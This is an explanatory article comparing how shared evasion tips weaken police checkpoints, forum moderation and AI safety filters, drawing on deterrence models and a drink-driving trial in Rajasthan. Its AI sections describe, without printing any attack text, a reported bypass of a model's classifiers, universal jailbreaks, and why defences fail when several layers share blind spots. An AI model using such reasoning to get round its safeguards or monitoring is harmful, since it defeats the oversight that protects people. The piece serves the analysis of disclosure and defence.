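# When shared information about evading detection weakens enforcement, moderation and AI safeguards

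## What detection layers do and how people share ways around them

Police forces, online platforms and AI companies all depend on checks that catch only some forbidden acts. A roadside breath test, a forum's moderation filter and a chatbot's safety filter are each a *detection layer*, meaning one of several checks that may catch such an act. People who face these checks share *evasion information*, meaning details of where, when or how a check operates, or of a method that gets past it. This can lower the layer's *protective value*, which is the harm the layer prevents compared with not having it. The loss ranges from almost none of that value to nearly all of it.

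A small case from Ibiza shows how drivers share ways around police checks. On a Sunday in early January 2026, officers of the Guardia Civil, a Spanish national police force, were running a routine check of vehicles and people at a roundabout on the Santa Eulària road. They stopped a car carrying two women, identified them and let them drive on. Minutes later traffic thinned, and the officers saw several cars turning onto a parallel road. They looked in a Telegram group where drivers post road incidents and found a message naming the roundabout. One of the women had sent it. According to Diario de Mallorca's *Un chivatazo muy caro* (2026), she faces a fine of between 601 and 30,000 euros. This was a general check, but Infobae's *Una conductora se enfrenta a una multa de hasta 30.000 euros* (2026) points out that a post like hers can also help drivers avoid alcohol and drug tests.

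Five months later, in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, a user called Pliny posted an alleged *jailbreak*, a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards. Anthropic disputed the claim. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. So the case is a better example of how people share alleged bypasses than of a bypass that worked.

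In both cases one person learned, or claimed to have learned, something about a check and broadcast it to strangers. The message about the roundabout was useful only until the officers left, whereas a prompt that actually worked would have kept working until Anthropic changed something.

### The layers around an AI model

Anthropic lists four layers of safeguards: access controls, which restrict who may use its less guarded models; safety training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests; *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful; and offline monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse in past activity. Other developers use similar methods. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes researchers putting small classifiers in front of models as a filter.

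Anthropic does not expect any one of these layers to be enough by itself. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company says it suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to make jailbreaks either narrow, meaning that they unblock one specific behaviour, or very expensive to produce. Developers most fear *universal jailbreaks*, which unblock a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic also aims to use monitoring to find and shut down the attacks that succeed, and it keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days for that purpose.

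Because the layers are separate, a prompt posted online may defeat one and fail at the next. VPNCentral, writing about the Fable 5 dispute, distinguishes persuading a model to drop a refusal from defeating a classifier outside the model. A claim that a jailbreak "works" therefore means little unless readers know which layers were switched on.

### Catching and deterring

A check can protect people by catching violations, as when an officer takes a drunk driver off the road. It can also protect them through *deterrence*, which means that people avoid committing violations because they expect to be caught and punished. According to The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, sobriety checkpoints aim to raise the public's perceived risk of arrest while also arresting the impaired drivers officers find.

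Much of a checkpoint's effect on drink driving probably comes from deterrence. New Zealand Police's *Expect a checkpoint* (2026) reports that officers in the Southland region carried out 2,000 breath tests over one weekend and apprehended 20 people for drink driving. That is at most one offender per hundred tests, in a weekend that the police considered bad. Any effect the other tests had on road safety came from people seeing them or talking about them afterwards.

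Research on punishment explains why sharing evasion information could weaken enforcement. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on his work, calls certainty "vastly more powerful". Nagin also breaks the certainty of punishment into a series of probabilities, starting with the chance of apprehension and then the chance of conviction given apprehension. A post that gives away a checkpoint can lower the chance of apprehension, which is the probability that matters most to would-be offenders.

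A drunk driver who reads the post and turns off before the checkpoint avoids being caught, while a sober driver who turns off to save ten minutes doesn't make the roads less safe. The post therefore reduces the number of offenders caught by at most the number who read it in time and act on it.

Messages about police checkpoints can weaken or strengthen deterrence, depending on whether they make drivers think they are less or more likely to be stopped. Antonio Hidalgo Romero, who heads the Guardia Civil's traffic force in Galicia, told the Spanish press that drivers who get these messages feel immune because they have so little chance of being stopped, according to Infobae. This is an officer's impression, not a measurement. Police also advertise their own checkpoints. The Community Guide treats media publicity as an integral part of checkpoint programmes, and New Zealand Police tell drivers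 to expect checkpoints "anywhere and at any time". Such announcements raise the expected risk everywhere without showing drivers how to avoid the checkpoints. A driver who sees half a dozen posts about checks in one evening might likewise conclude that the police are out in force.

The effect of a warning also depends on what the check is for. In The Fermanagh Herald's *Fermanagh police criticise 'checkpoint warning' groups* (2026), police in Northern Ireland said they want people to drive lawfully all the time, not only after a tip-off. A speeding driver who gets a warning can slow down within seconds, so the warning produces some of the behaviour the police wanted, if only on that stretch of road. A drunk driver can't sober up on the way to the checkpoint, so the warning only helps him take another road.

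AI filters seem to have a much weaker deterrent effect. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This hardly punishes the user, who can rephrase and try again. Any real consequence has to come from monitoring. If so, nearly all of a classifier's protective value comes from catching harmful requests, and a method that reliably evades it leaves little protection.

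### What people share, and how long it stays useful

Evasion information can concern the place and time of a check, the criteria it applies, or a working method that defeats it.

Information about the place and time of a check goes out of date, and how quickly depends on how often the operator changes them. *Social media alters strategy on DUI enforcement* (Thorsen, 2013) reports that the sheriff's office in Jefferson County, Missouri, used to run large checkpoints that stayed in one spot for hours. After people began sharing the locations on Facebook and Twitter, traffic and arrests at the checkpoints fell significantly, and the office changed its approach. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire describes a homeowner who digs a pit on a path and covers it with leaves. The trap works well on the first trespasser but badly on anyone who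 has heard about it. If the homeowner keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, even a perfect map of last week's pits is worthless, though this takes a lot of digging. A regular timetable weakens this defence. If a check returns to the same crossing every Friday, people can share that pattern, which stays useful for much longer than a single sighting.

Detection criteria stay the same until the operator changes them, and operators often publish them. The Conversation's *Police location sites on Facebook are helping drivers avoid detection* treats it as common knowledge that roadside drug tests across Australia screen for three drugs: marijuana, MDMA and methamphetamine. Anthropic has published a long list of the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block and should allow, while noting that the classifiers may change. Legitimate users need this information.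 Knowing the criteria mainly helps people evade detection if they are willing to switch to something the check doesn't cover. A driver who takes methamphetamine still fails the test, even if they know it screens for that drug.

A method of evading a check works until someone repairs the check. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Anthropic's model Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says in *Redeploying Fable 5* blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The repair took less than three weeks, but few jailbreaks will create that much pressure to fix them.

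Evasion methods are also easy to copy and reuse. Swire observes that whoever learns to break one copy of a mass-market program may have learned to break all of them, and *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full public disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster and further than limited disclosure did. The problem is worst for *open-weight models*, which are AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot update or withdraw the downloaded copies, so a method that works on one of them will keep working on it permanently.

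This is the reasoning behind *coordinated disclosure*, the practice of telling the responsible developer about a flaw first and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. It makes most sense when someone can fix the flaw. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity reflects the same concern in "discoverability", one of its four axes. A technique that is already public gets the full score on this axis, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

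### Learning alone and learning from others

People learn about a check by running into it or by hearing about it from others. In *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, Stafford and Warr (1993) proposed a single theory of deterrence based on four kinds of experience: being punished, avoiding punishment, and knowing of others who were punished or avoided it. Someone who drives home drunk and meets no police has avoided punishment directly, while a friend who hears the story at work experiences that avoidance vicariously. A later test, *Beyond Stafford and Warr's reconceptualization of deterrence*, found that both personal and vicarious avoidance were associated with more offending. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since people who offend more often also have more chances to avoid punishment.

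A trespasser learning on his own has to risk falling into the pit, and what he learns stays with him. In Swire's example, once he radios his friends, every later trespasser knows what he learned without having taken the same risk. Some defences give the trespasser nothing to pass on. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which people don't notice when it films them. Monitoring AI accounts after the fact is somewhat similar. A user whose prompt succeeded may post it in good faith, unaware that the company has already flagged the conversation.

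Shared information may be wrong or late, and the recipient may not understand it. Swire describes "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who follow someone else's instructions and get stuck when a step fails. The security experts he interviewed thought that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. That was their impression in 2001, so it deserves only modest weight now.

Sharing a way around enforcement also tips off the enforcer, whereas a driver who works out the checkpoints alone and keeps quiet gives the police nothing to find. The officers in Ibiza only had to open the Telegram group. In Godavarikhani, in the Indian state of Telangana, police saw the warnings in a WhatsApp group that tracked drunk-driving checks after they caught one of its members. A sub-inspector then joined the group and posted a selfie video telling members that police had noted their phone numbers. Most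 of them, including the administrator, left at once, according to The Siasat Daily's *WhatsApp group created to escape drunk driving checks comes to light*.

Some of the evidence concerns only people who worked out a pattern for themselves, rather than learning it from others. These studies can measure how much less effective a check becomes once offenders know about it, but not how many offenders would learn about it through a group chat. Estimating the damage from sharing requires both numbers.

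### Displacement, coverage and false positives

*Displacement* means moving a violation to a place, time, wording or system that nobody checks, instead of giving it up. For example, a drunk driver in Ibiza takes the parallel road. With AI, the violator may switch to a different model. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. If that is right, the block protected little, so bypassing it removed little protection. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion because its newest model was off the market at the time.

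*Coverage* is the share of active checks that shared reports reveal correctly and in time. A *police location community* is an online group or page where people post the locations of current checks. Suppose police run ten checks on a Friday night and the community reports six, but two of the reports go up after the officers have left and one names the wrong street. Coverage is then three in ten, and a driver who trusts the group can still meet any of the other seven checks. A jailbreak has no real equivalent of those seven checks, because a prompt that defeats a filter tends to do so wherever the same filter runs.

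A *false positive* is a harmless act or request that a check wrongly flags or blocks, such as a programmer's request for help with an ordinary bug. Developers accept some of these on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably fine. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early system raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and that its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic on another model. But fixing a bypass can raise the rate again. The classifier that closed the Amazon bypass flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding, and users had already been complaining that the model was too restrictive, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government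 ban* notes. A jailbreak can therefore also make the model less useful for people who never saw it and wouldn't have used it.

A sobriety checkpoint loses most of its value once someone posts its location if it stays in place all night, has an easy detour, and is in a town where every drinker reads the same group. Sharing should matter much less for random patrols that move every half hour. Most real checks fall somewhere between these extremes, and economic models of enforcement suggest which features should determine how much value a check loses.

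## Models of when disclosure helps or harms enforcement

Telling drivers where the police are can make a road safer or much less safe, depending on how many police there are and how much drivers gain by speeding. Lazear (2004) showed this in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, using a model built mainly to study school exams. Drivers who know where the police are slow down there and nowhere else, just as pupils who know the exam questions learn those answers and little else. Lazear examined when disclosure is still better than secrecy despite this effect.

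### Few police or many

Suppose a road is Z miles long and G officers each watch one mile of it. An officer who sees a driver speeding fines him K. The driver gains V, in time or pleasure, for every mile he speeds.

Suppose police patrol G of a road's Z miles, the fine for speeding is K, and a driver gains V from each mile he speeds. If the police choose their miles at random and keep them secret, the expected fine for speeding on any mile is KG/Z. The driver obeys everywhere if that is more than V, and nowhere if it is less. If the police publish their positions, he faces the full fine on the G patrolled miles and none on the others, so he obeys only on the patrolled miles, as long as K is more than V.

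Secrecy therefore works better on drivers whose V is below KG/Z. Announcing works better on drivers whose V is between KG/Z and K, because they always speed under secrecy. Drivers whose V is above K speed whatever the police do.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not Lazear's, show how large the difference can be. Suppose 5 officers each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding is $200. If their positions are secret, the expected fine is $200 × 5/100, or $10 a mile, so a driver who gains $4 a mile by speeding obeys on all 100 miles and one who gains $15 a mile obeys on none. If both drivers know the positions, each obeys only on the 5 patrolled miles, which is 95 fewer than before for the first driver and 5 more for the second.

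More officers or a higher fine would make secrecy deter the $15 driver too. With eight officers in secret positions, the expected fine is $16 a mile, so he obeys everywhere. A force with very few officers may therefore lose little deterrence when its positions leak, because hardly anyone was obeying out of fear of a fine, while a well-staffed force has more to lose.

Police can also announce a stretch of road without saying where on it they are. Lazear models this as announcing that checks are limited to a fraction q of the miles, which raises the expected fine on those miles to KG/(qZ). In the example, if the police announce that all five officers are within a particular 66 miles, the expected fine there is $1,000/66, just over $15, so the $15 driver obeys on 66 miles instead of 5 or none. If someone then posts the five exact positions, he obeys on only 5 miles, so police who announce their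 checks can still benefit from keeping the exact positions secret.

Real roads carry a mixture of drivers. If half gain $4 a mile and half gain $15, secrecy produces 50 miles of compliance on average and the 66-mile announcement produces 66. If four in five are $4 drivers, secrecy produces 80 miles, more than the announcement's 66. Lazear's general rule is that secrecy is best when the number of drivers falls steadily as the gain from speeding rises, so that most have little to gain. Announcing exact positions is best when the number of drivers rises steeply enough with the gain, all the way up to the fine. A distribution with a peak in the middle can favour announcing a stretch. The published version, Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), describes this as a need to concentrate incentives on people whose costs of action are high.

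Lazear assumes that drivers decide about each mile separately, which is reasonable for speeding but not for drink driving. A drunk driver who knows where the police are will take another way home if he has one, so the announcement doesn't prevent even those five miles of drunk driving. If he has no other route, he may leave the car where it is. The case for announcing exact positions to deter drink driving therefore depends heavily on whether drivers can avoid them.

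### When drivers know only some of the positions

A police location community may not report every officer. The following arithmetic extends the example to that case and is not Lazear's. Each correct report leaves one fewer officer whose location is unknown and one fewer mile where the remaining officers might be. With k officers reported, the expected fine on an unreported mile is $200 × (5 − k)/(100 − k). The table shows the number of miles on which each driver obeys.

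| Officers reported | Expected fine on an unreported mile | Driver gaining $1 | Driver gaining $4 | Driver gaining $9 | Driver gaining $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | $8.08 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $6.12 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | $4.12 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | $2.08 | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | $0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

As reports come in, the $4 driver obeys everywhere until the unreported officers are too few to deter him, and then he speeds on every unreported mile. If coverage could take any value instead of moving in fifths, he would start speeding once about 61% of the police were reported. The $9 driver, who was only just deterred, starts speeding after a single report. So the same group chat could have almost no effect on drivers in one town and a large effect in another where drivers were already closer to speeding.

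Complete reports that reach a minority of drivers can reduce compliance more than partial reports that reach everyone. If 40% of the $4 drivers have complete reports and the others have none, average compliance is 62 miles, because 60% of drivers obey on 100 miles and 40% obey on 5. If every $4 driver instead has reports of two out of five officers, which is also 40%, nobody's behaviour changes.

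### Crackdowns that police announce in advance

Police sometimes concentrate officers in one place for a short time and announce it beforehand. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) ask why a force that only wanted to minimise crime would do this. They define a random crackdown as one in which police choose the place or group arbitrarily, not because it contains more offenders, and inform the people affected before those people decide whether to offend.

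Their example has 100 citizens. Fifty would never commit a crime, and the other fifty would commit one unless they were certain that police would catch them. Police can check only 50 people and can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, all fifty potential offenders go ahead, and the crime rate is 50%. Half of the citizens have brown eyes, and eye colour is unrelated to crime. If police check only the brown-eyed people, and everyone knows it, the 25 brown-eyed potential offenders commit no crime. The other 25 still offend, so the crime rate falls to 25%.

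This works only because police publicise it. Brown-eyed offenders who still believed their risk was one in two would go ahead, and police would catch them without preventing their crimes.

A person who gains x from a crime and faces a penalty T with probability p offends if x is greater than pT. Eeckhout and colleagues show that police never need more than two levels of p to minimise crime. Two levels work better than one when a small increase in risk deters hardly anyone but a large increase deters many, because spreading officers evenly then wastes them. If every extra bit of risk deters fewer people than the last, police do better to watch everyone equally.

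The result also depends on what the police want to minimise. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005), an earlier version of the theory, models a population whose gains from crime range evenly from zero up to the penalty, with enough police to check half of it. If police check people at random, half the population offends and police catch half of those offenders, so a quarter of the population offends undetected. If police announce that they will check one half and ignore the other, everyone in the ignored half offends, so total crime is the same but half the population now offends undetected.

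Reducing undetected crime is the better goal when catching the offender removes the danger, as when police seize an illegal gun. The same is arguably true of stopping a drunk driver before he hits anyone. If so, the argument for announced crackdowns is weaker for breath tests than for speed cameras.

Eeckhout and colleagues also assume that offenders can't easily move from the watched group to the unwatched one. If the brown-eyed offenders in their example could wear blue contact lenses, all 25 would presumably do so, and the crime rate would return to 50%. The parallel road in Ibiza let drivers make a similar switch.

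They tested the theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders, using records from 2000 to 2003 that covered 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. Police there advertised some radar checks through newspapers, radio, the internet and local restaurants. Each announcement named a motorway section of 30 to 40 kilometres and a six-hour period. The radar ran for about three of those hours on average and covered only one direction, so a driver on an announced section had roughly a one in four chance of passing a working radar. The 2005 paper puts the probability at 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the road, compared with 0.001 to 0.03 on unannounced sections.

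Drivers could have left the motorway to avoid an announced check, but they would have had to use country roads with traffic lights and speed limits of 50 to 90 kilometres an hour. Eeckhout and colleagues argue that drivers would lose more time this way than they save by speeding. The argument is sensible, but they didn't observe which routes drivers took, so they couldn't measure how many left the motorway.

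The police announced the section but usually hid the machine, so that drivers wouldn't brake in front of it and then speed up again. This is close to Lazear's announced stretch. If a community that shares police locations posted the machine's exact position, speeding drivers would face a near-certain ticket at that spot and no risk elsewhere, instead of a one-in-four risk over 30 kilometres or more. The police had released only the information that slowed drivers down over a long distance.

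The criminologist Lawrence Sherman had a different explanation for why crackdowns work. According to Eeckhout and colleagues, he saw a crackdown as a bluff that leaves people overestimating their risk of being caught after the extra officers have gone. He advised police to publicise crackdowns heavily and withdraw in secret, and warned that the bluff could stop working if overused. On this view, revealing that the officers have left seriously weakens deterrence, but in the model of Eeckhout and colleagues it has no effect because offenders already know how closely police are watching them.

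### Swire's model of hidden defences

Lazear, and Eeckhout and colleagues, studied how people respond to a risk of punishment. Computer attackers often face no such risk and just want to get in. Swire's model, in which a covered pit catches the first trespasser but not his friends, suits this case better.

In Swire's model, the value of hiding a defence depends on how well it works against someone meeting it for the first time, how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, how well they share what they learn, and how much the defender can change the defence between attempts. In his 2001 draft, he suggests that the three factors concerning attackers' attempts, learning and sharing can be reduced to how closely each attack resembles a first attack. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) calls this the "uniqueness" of the defence.

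One of Swire's examples is a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. A burglar facing eleven deadly traps and one safe door would probably not try to get in, but a hacker with many copies of the program can lose eleven of them and still get in with the twelfth. He can then tell everyone else which way works, so they will need only one attempt. Swire compares this to video games, where players post complete walkthroughs online almost as soon as a game comes out.

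Attackers can probe a company's firewall repeatedly with little effort, whereas attacking a walled city took an army. Swire reports that US military computers were already receiving over 10,000 attacks a month around 2001. A defensive trick that works ten times in a row won't last long against that many attacks. He concludes that designers of firewalls, mass-market software and encryption should rely on defences that hold even when the attacker knows how they work. The only secret should be the password or key, which each user can change without redesigning anything.

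AI safety filters are more like the firewall than the pit, since a user who sees a refusal learns at once that the wording failed and can try another. Roadside checks have features of both, because drivers can share a patrol's location as easily as users can share a prompt, but police can move a patrol much faster than a company can retrain a classifier.

The 2004 paper adds the possible benefit to defenders. Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases:

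- Disclosure helps attackers but not defenders. He calls this the military paradigm.
- Disclosure helps defenders and gives attackers little. This is what supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, generally expect.
- Disclosure helps both, which he calls information sharing.
- Disclosure makes little difference to either, because the information is already in the public domain.

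A post giving the location of a checkpoint fits mostly with the military case. The police already know where the checkpoint is, so they learn only that someone is telling others. A published jailbreak is closer to information sharing, because the developer may not have known about the flaw and can now repair it. This is a reason to disclose some jailbreaks, but not to publish them before the developer has had a chance to act.

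Information shared with defenders is hardest to keep from attackers when many defenders have to act on it. Swire points out that if millions of people have to install a patch, the company can hardly tell them all about the flaw without attackers hearing too. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it without telling any user how the attack worked. With an open-weight model, each person running a copy would have to install the new safeguard, and those who want the harmful answers won't install it.

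Security specialists objected to Swire's model. Aitel (2004), writing on the Full Disclosure mailing list, rejected his claim that there is no necessary difference between physical and computer security. Aitel argued that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. This is a fair point about repair, since nobody fixes a hole they don't know about. Aitel also objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can run it as often as he likes. Swire answered that this argument fails when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker doesn't have continuous access. His answer applies to hosted AI models, because the company can close the account of someone who keeps probing, but not to downloaded ones, because the company can't even see what people try on them.

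Putting numbers into the model is difficult. In a reply on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. The model is better for comparing two defences than for predicting how many attacks will get through either.

The people who decide what to hide do not always have security in mind. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates security motives for secrecy from competitive ones, such as protecting a trade secret. Swire's 2001 draft argues that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to hide more than is good for security. A police force's or company's claim that disclosure would be dangerous is therefore only weak evidence that it would be.

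### Layers and repair time

Lazear's driver faces only one kind of check, whereas AI developers use several. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, meaning that a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Then 0.1% of harmful requests get through all three (10% × 10% × 10%). If a method completely defeats one layer, this share rises to 1%. It rises to 10% if the method defeats two layers, and to 100% if it defeats all three.

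Defeating one layer of safeguards can look trivial or serious depending on whether one counts the harmful requests stopped or those that get through. If the share stopped falls from 99.9% to 99%, ten times as many get through. A persistent user also needs fewer attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a user needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of getting at least one through, but at 1% he needs only about 69. Monitoring is probably less likely to detect a user who makes 69 attempts than one who makes 693.

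These numbers also help explain why developers worry so much about methods that defeat every layer. If every attacker knows how to defeat one layer, 1% of harmful requests succeed. If only 2% of attackers have any method, but it defeats all three layers, about 2.1% of requests succeed, which is roughly twice as many.

The assumption that the layers fail independently is probably too optimistic. Developers may train different layers on similar examples, so an unusual request that confuses one could confuse them all. If just 1% of harmful requests had some feature that all three layers missed, at least 1% would get through before anyone shared anything. Multiplying the miss rates together would then underestimate the share that gets through by a factor of at least ten. Anyone who found that feature and posted it would be sharing a method that works against all three layers.

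The damage also grows with the time it takes to repair a flaw. If people use a method 100 times a day and it works half the time, it produces 350 successes if the developer fixes the flaw in 7 days and 5,000 if the fix takes 100 days. Moving a checkpoint counts as a fast repair.

Steady use is a simplification, because interest in a method may fade. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that total exploits of a software flaw grow roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. If jailbreaks followed that pattern, and 350 attempts succeeded in the first week, the total after 100 days would be about 1,300, compared with 5,000 under steady use. Slow repair would still be harmful, but the first days would matter much more than the later ones. A developer who took three weeks to fix a flaw would already have let through nearly half of the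 successful attempts expected over 100 days.

Publication can also speed up the fix. If five people a day quietly use a method that the developer doesn't know about, and half of the attempts again succeed, there are 250 successes over 100 days. If someone publishes the method, use jumps to 100 attempts a day, and the developer notices and fixes it in four days, there are 200, so publishing slightly reduces the harm. If the fix takes six days, there are 300, and publishing increases it. If the finder tells only the developer, who still needs four days, there are 10. On these numbers, coordinated disclosure easily beats both silence and publication, provided that the developer acts on a private report as quickly as on a public one, which people who publish early often doubt.

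### Whether offenders calculate

Most of these results assume that offenders know their risk and weigh it against what they gain. But few drivers, for example, know how many officers are on duty on a given night. Whether offenders know their risk affects both the direction and the size of the predicted effect.

Suppose the driver who gains $4 a mile believes there is one officer on the 100 miles when there are really five. He puts the expected fine at $2 a mile, so he speeds everywhere. Then he opens a group chat and sees three officers reported. If he concludes that there must be about five in all, his expected fine rises to $4.12 on each unreported mile, and he obeys on the whole road. The same reports would have changed nothing for a driver who already knew the true number. Shared locations can therefore strengthen deterrence among people who had underestimated the number of officers,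 at least until the reports become complete. Seeing few reports could weaken deterrence among people who had overestimated it.

Some people never consider offending, so they don't weigh the risk. Half of the citizens in the eye-colour example would never commit a crime, and Lazear similarly allows for teachers who enjoy teaching and would do some of it without any test. Evasion information can't make such people less compliant. It also has little effect on whether people offend if they would do so whatever the risk, though it can help them avoid being stopped. Sharing it reduces deterrence among the people in between, whose number varies by offence.

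Theories that assume offenders weigh risks fit drink driving poorly, because alcohol impairs the judgement needed to do so. But some drivers decide whether to take the car before their first drink. Checkpoint information that reaches them then could affect deterrence, while a warning at closing time may only change their route. Researchers couldn't separate these effects with a single survey question about whether someone reads checkpoint posts.

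The Belgian records give the assumption some support. Eeckhout and colleagues used the difference in speeding between announced and unannounced periods to estimate what more enforcement would achieve, and concluded that the benefit in lives saved was close to the cost. If drivers had ignored the announcements, there would have been no such difference. But drivers may have slowed down because the announcements reminded them of the police, without comparing probabilities. Many may also not have been paying close attention, since they were no less likely to speed past the radar in the few cases where it was visible (under 1% of the data).

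Lazear's model fits AI users poorly unless they fear losing their account or being prosecuted, because a refusal alone is a minor penalty. Swire's model fits them better. For roadside checks, the assumption needs direct testing, which researchers have done through surveys of how likely drivers think the police are to catch them and a randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India.

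### Six conditions for a large loss

Taken together, the models imply that sharing does the most damage under six conditions:

1. Would-be offenders see the information and want it. A thousand sober commuters reading about a checkpoint don't weaken it, and neither does a jailbreak that nobody with harmful aims finds.
2. The information is accurate and arrives in time. For deterrence the loss can be sudden, because a driver may ignore half-complete reports and then change his behaviour when one more arrives.
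3. Deterrence had rested on uncertainty. People must have been obeying because they didn't know where the check was, as the $4 driver did. This condition matters less for AI filters, which protect mainly by blocking requests.
4. Repair is slow or costly. Moving a patrol car may take minutes, but retraining a classifier can take weeks and may bring more false positives.
5. One method defeats several layers or systems. Otherwise the remaining layers stop most of what gets past the first.
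6. Offenders would not have found the method alone. If 80 of 100 users would have worked it out for themselves within a day, the post is responsible for little more than the other 20.

Few real cases are likely to meet all six conditions. A large loss doesn't always require all six, since a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model could do great damage even if there were no deterrence to undermine. The sixth condition is the hardest to check because it requires knowing what offenders would have done without the disclosure.

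## Field experiments on checks that offenders can predict

A driver who meets a checkpoint on the same road three Fridays in a row can guess where it will be on the fourth without hearing from other drivers. Economists have measured how much such predictability reduces protection by randomly assigning some places a predictable check and others one that moved around.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

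In 2010 and 2011, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan ran a campaign against drink driving as a randomised trial. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) report in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* that there had been almost no enforcement before the campaign. Surveyors visited police stations outside the campaign on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on only seven.

The researchers randomly assigned 147 of the trial's 223 police stations to run checkpoints and kept 76 for comparison. (Some accounts give smaller numbers. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, for example, covers only the 183 stations in the second of two rounds.) Before the assignment, each police chief ranked the three best places in the area for catching drunk drivers. Of the 147 stations, 75 kept as far as possible to the top-ranked place and the chief's preferred day, while the other 72 moved among all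 three places on random days. In the second round, the researchers also randomly varied whether a station ran one, two or three checkpoints a week. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 pm, and each campaign lasted one to three months.

Night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% across all the stations that ran checkpoints, counting the campaign and the 90 days after it. People often quote these figures as the effect of rotation alone, because Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) presented them that way in the abstract of an earlier version, and the same mistake appears in the 2024 abstract. The 2024 paper's estimates for rotating stations that used their own officers are larger, with falls of 35% in accidents and 36% in deaths. Nearly half of the rotating stations used special teams from a reserve force instead, and averaging over both kinds of staff gives a fall in accidents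 of about 30%, close to the 29% that J-PAL reports.

Fixed checkpoints reduced accidents much less than rotating ones did, by an estimated 8%, which could easily be chance. The gap between the two is fairly solid, since chance alone would produce one that large less than 2% of the time. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Fixed checkpoints may well have saved some lives, with an estimated fall in deaths of 22%, but the trial recorded too few deaths to reliably distinguish this from zero or from the 36% fall at rotating stations. An average station had only about one night-time death every two months.

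Daytime accidents in the rotating areas rose by an estimated 6%, or about half the number of accidents that rotation prevented at night. This too may be chance, but Banerjee and colleagues suggest that some drivers, drunk or sober, may have started travelling earlier. If so, part of the night-time reduction came from accidents shifting to the day. The analysis also can't be checked against a public plan from before the trial, because the registry entry, Banerjee's *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2017), dates from almost six years after the last checkpoints.

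### How drivers learned

Surveyors also counted the drunk drivers police caught each night, about 1.3 on average. At fixed checkpoints, each additional checkpoint per week reduced the nightly catch by about half a driver. The catch there also fell by about a tenth of a driver each week, which would add up to roughly one fewer per night by the end of a ten-week campaign. At rotating checkpoints, the catch barely changed with the number of checkpoints per week or over time.

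The number of drunk drivers caught more likely fell because drivers took other roads than because they stopped driving drunk. If they had stopped, accidents should have fallen clearly in the fixed areas too, and they didn't. But a police force that judged its work by arrests might well read the drop as a sign that people had stopped driving drunk.

As a further test, police ran one last checkpoint at the second-ranked place in the week after each campaign, including in areas that had never had a checkpoint there. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in the rotating areas than in the comparison areas, and 32% fewer in the fixed areas. The 32% figure is imprecise, partly because only 109 stations carried out the final check. Still, if drunk drivers in the fixed areas had simply moved from the first road to the second, police should have caught more of them there.

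To explain this, Banerjee and colleagues model the driver's choice as a *multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. He learns a machine's odds only by playing it, so he must choose between the one that has paid best so far and others he knows little about. In Rajasthan, the three roads correspond to the machines. In the model, a driver who stays home or sober takes no risk but doesn't learn where the police are.

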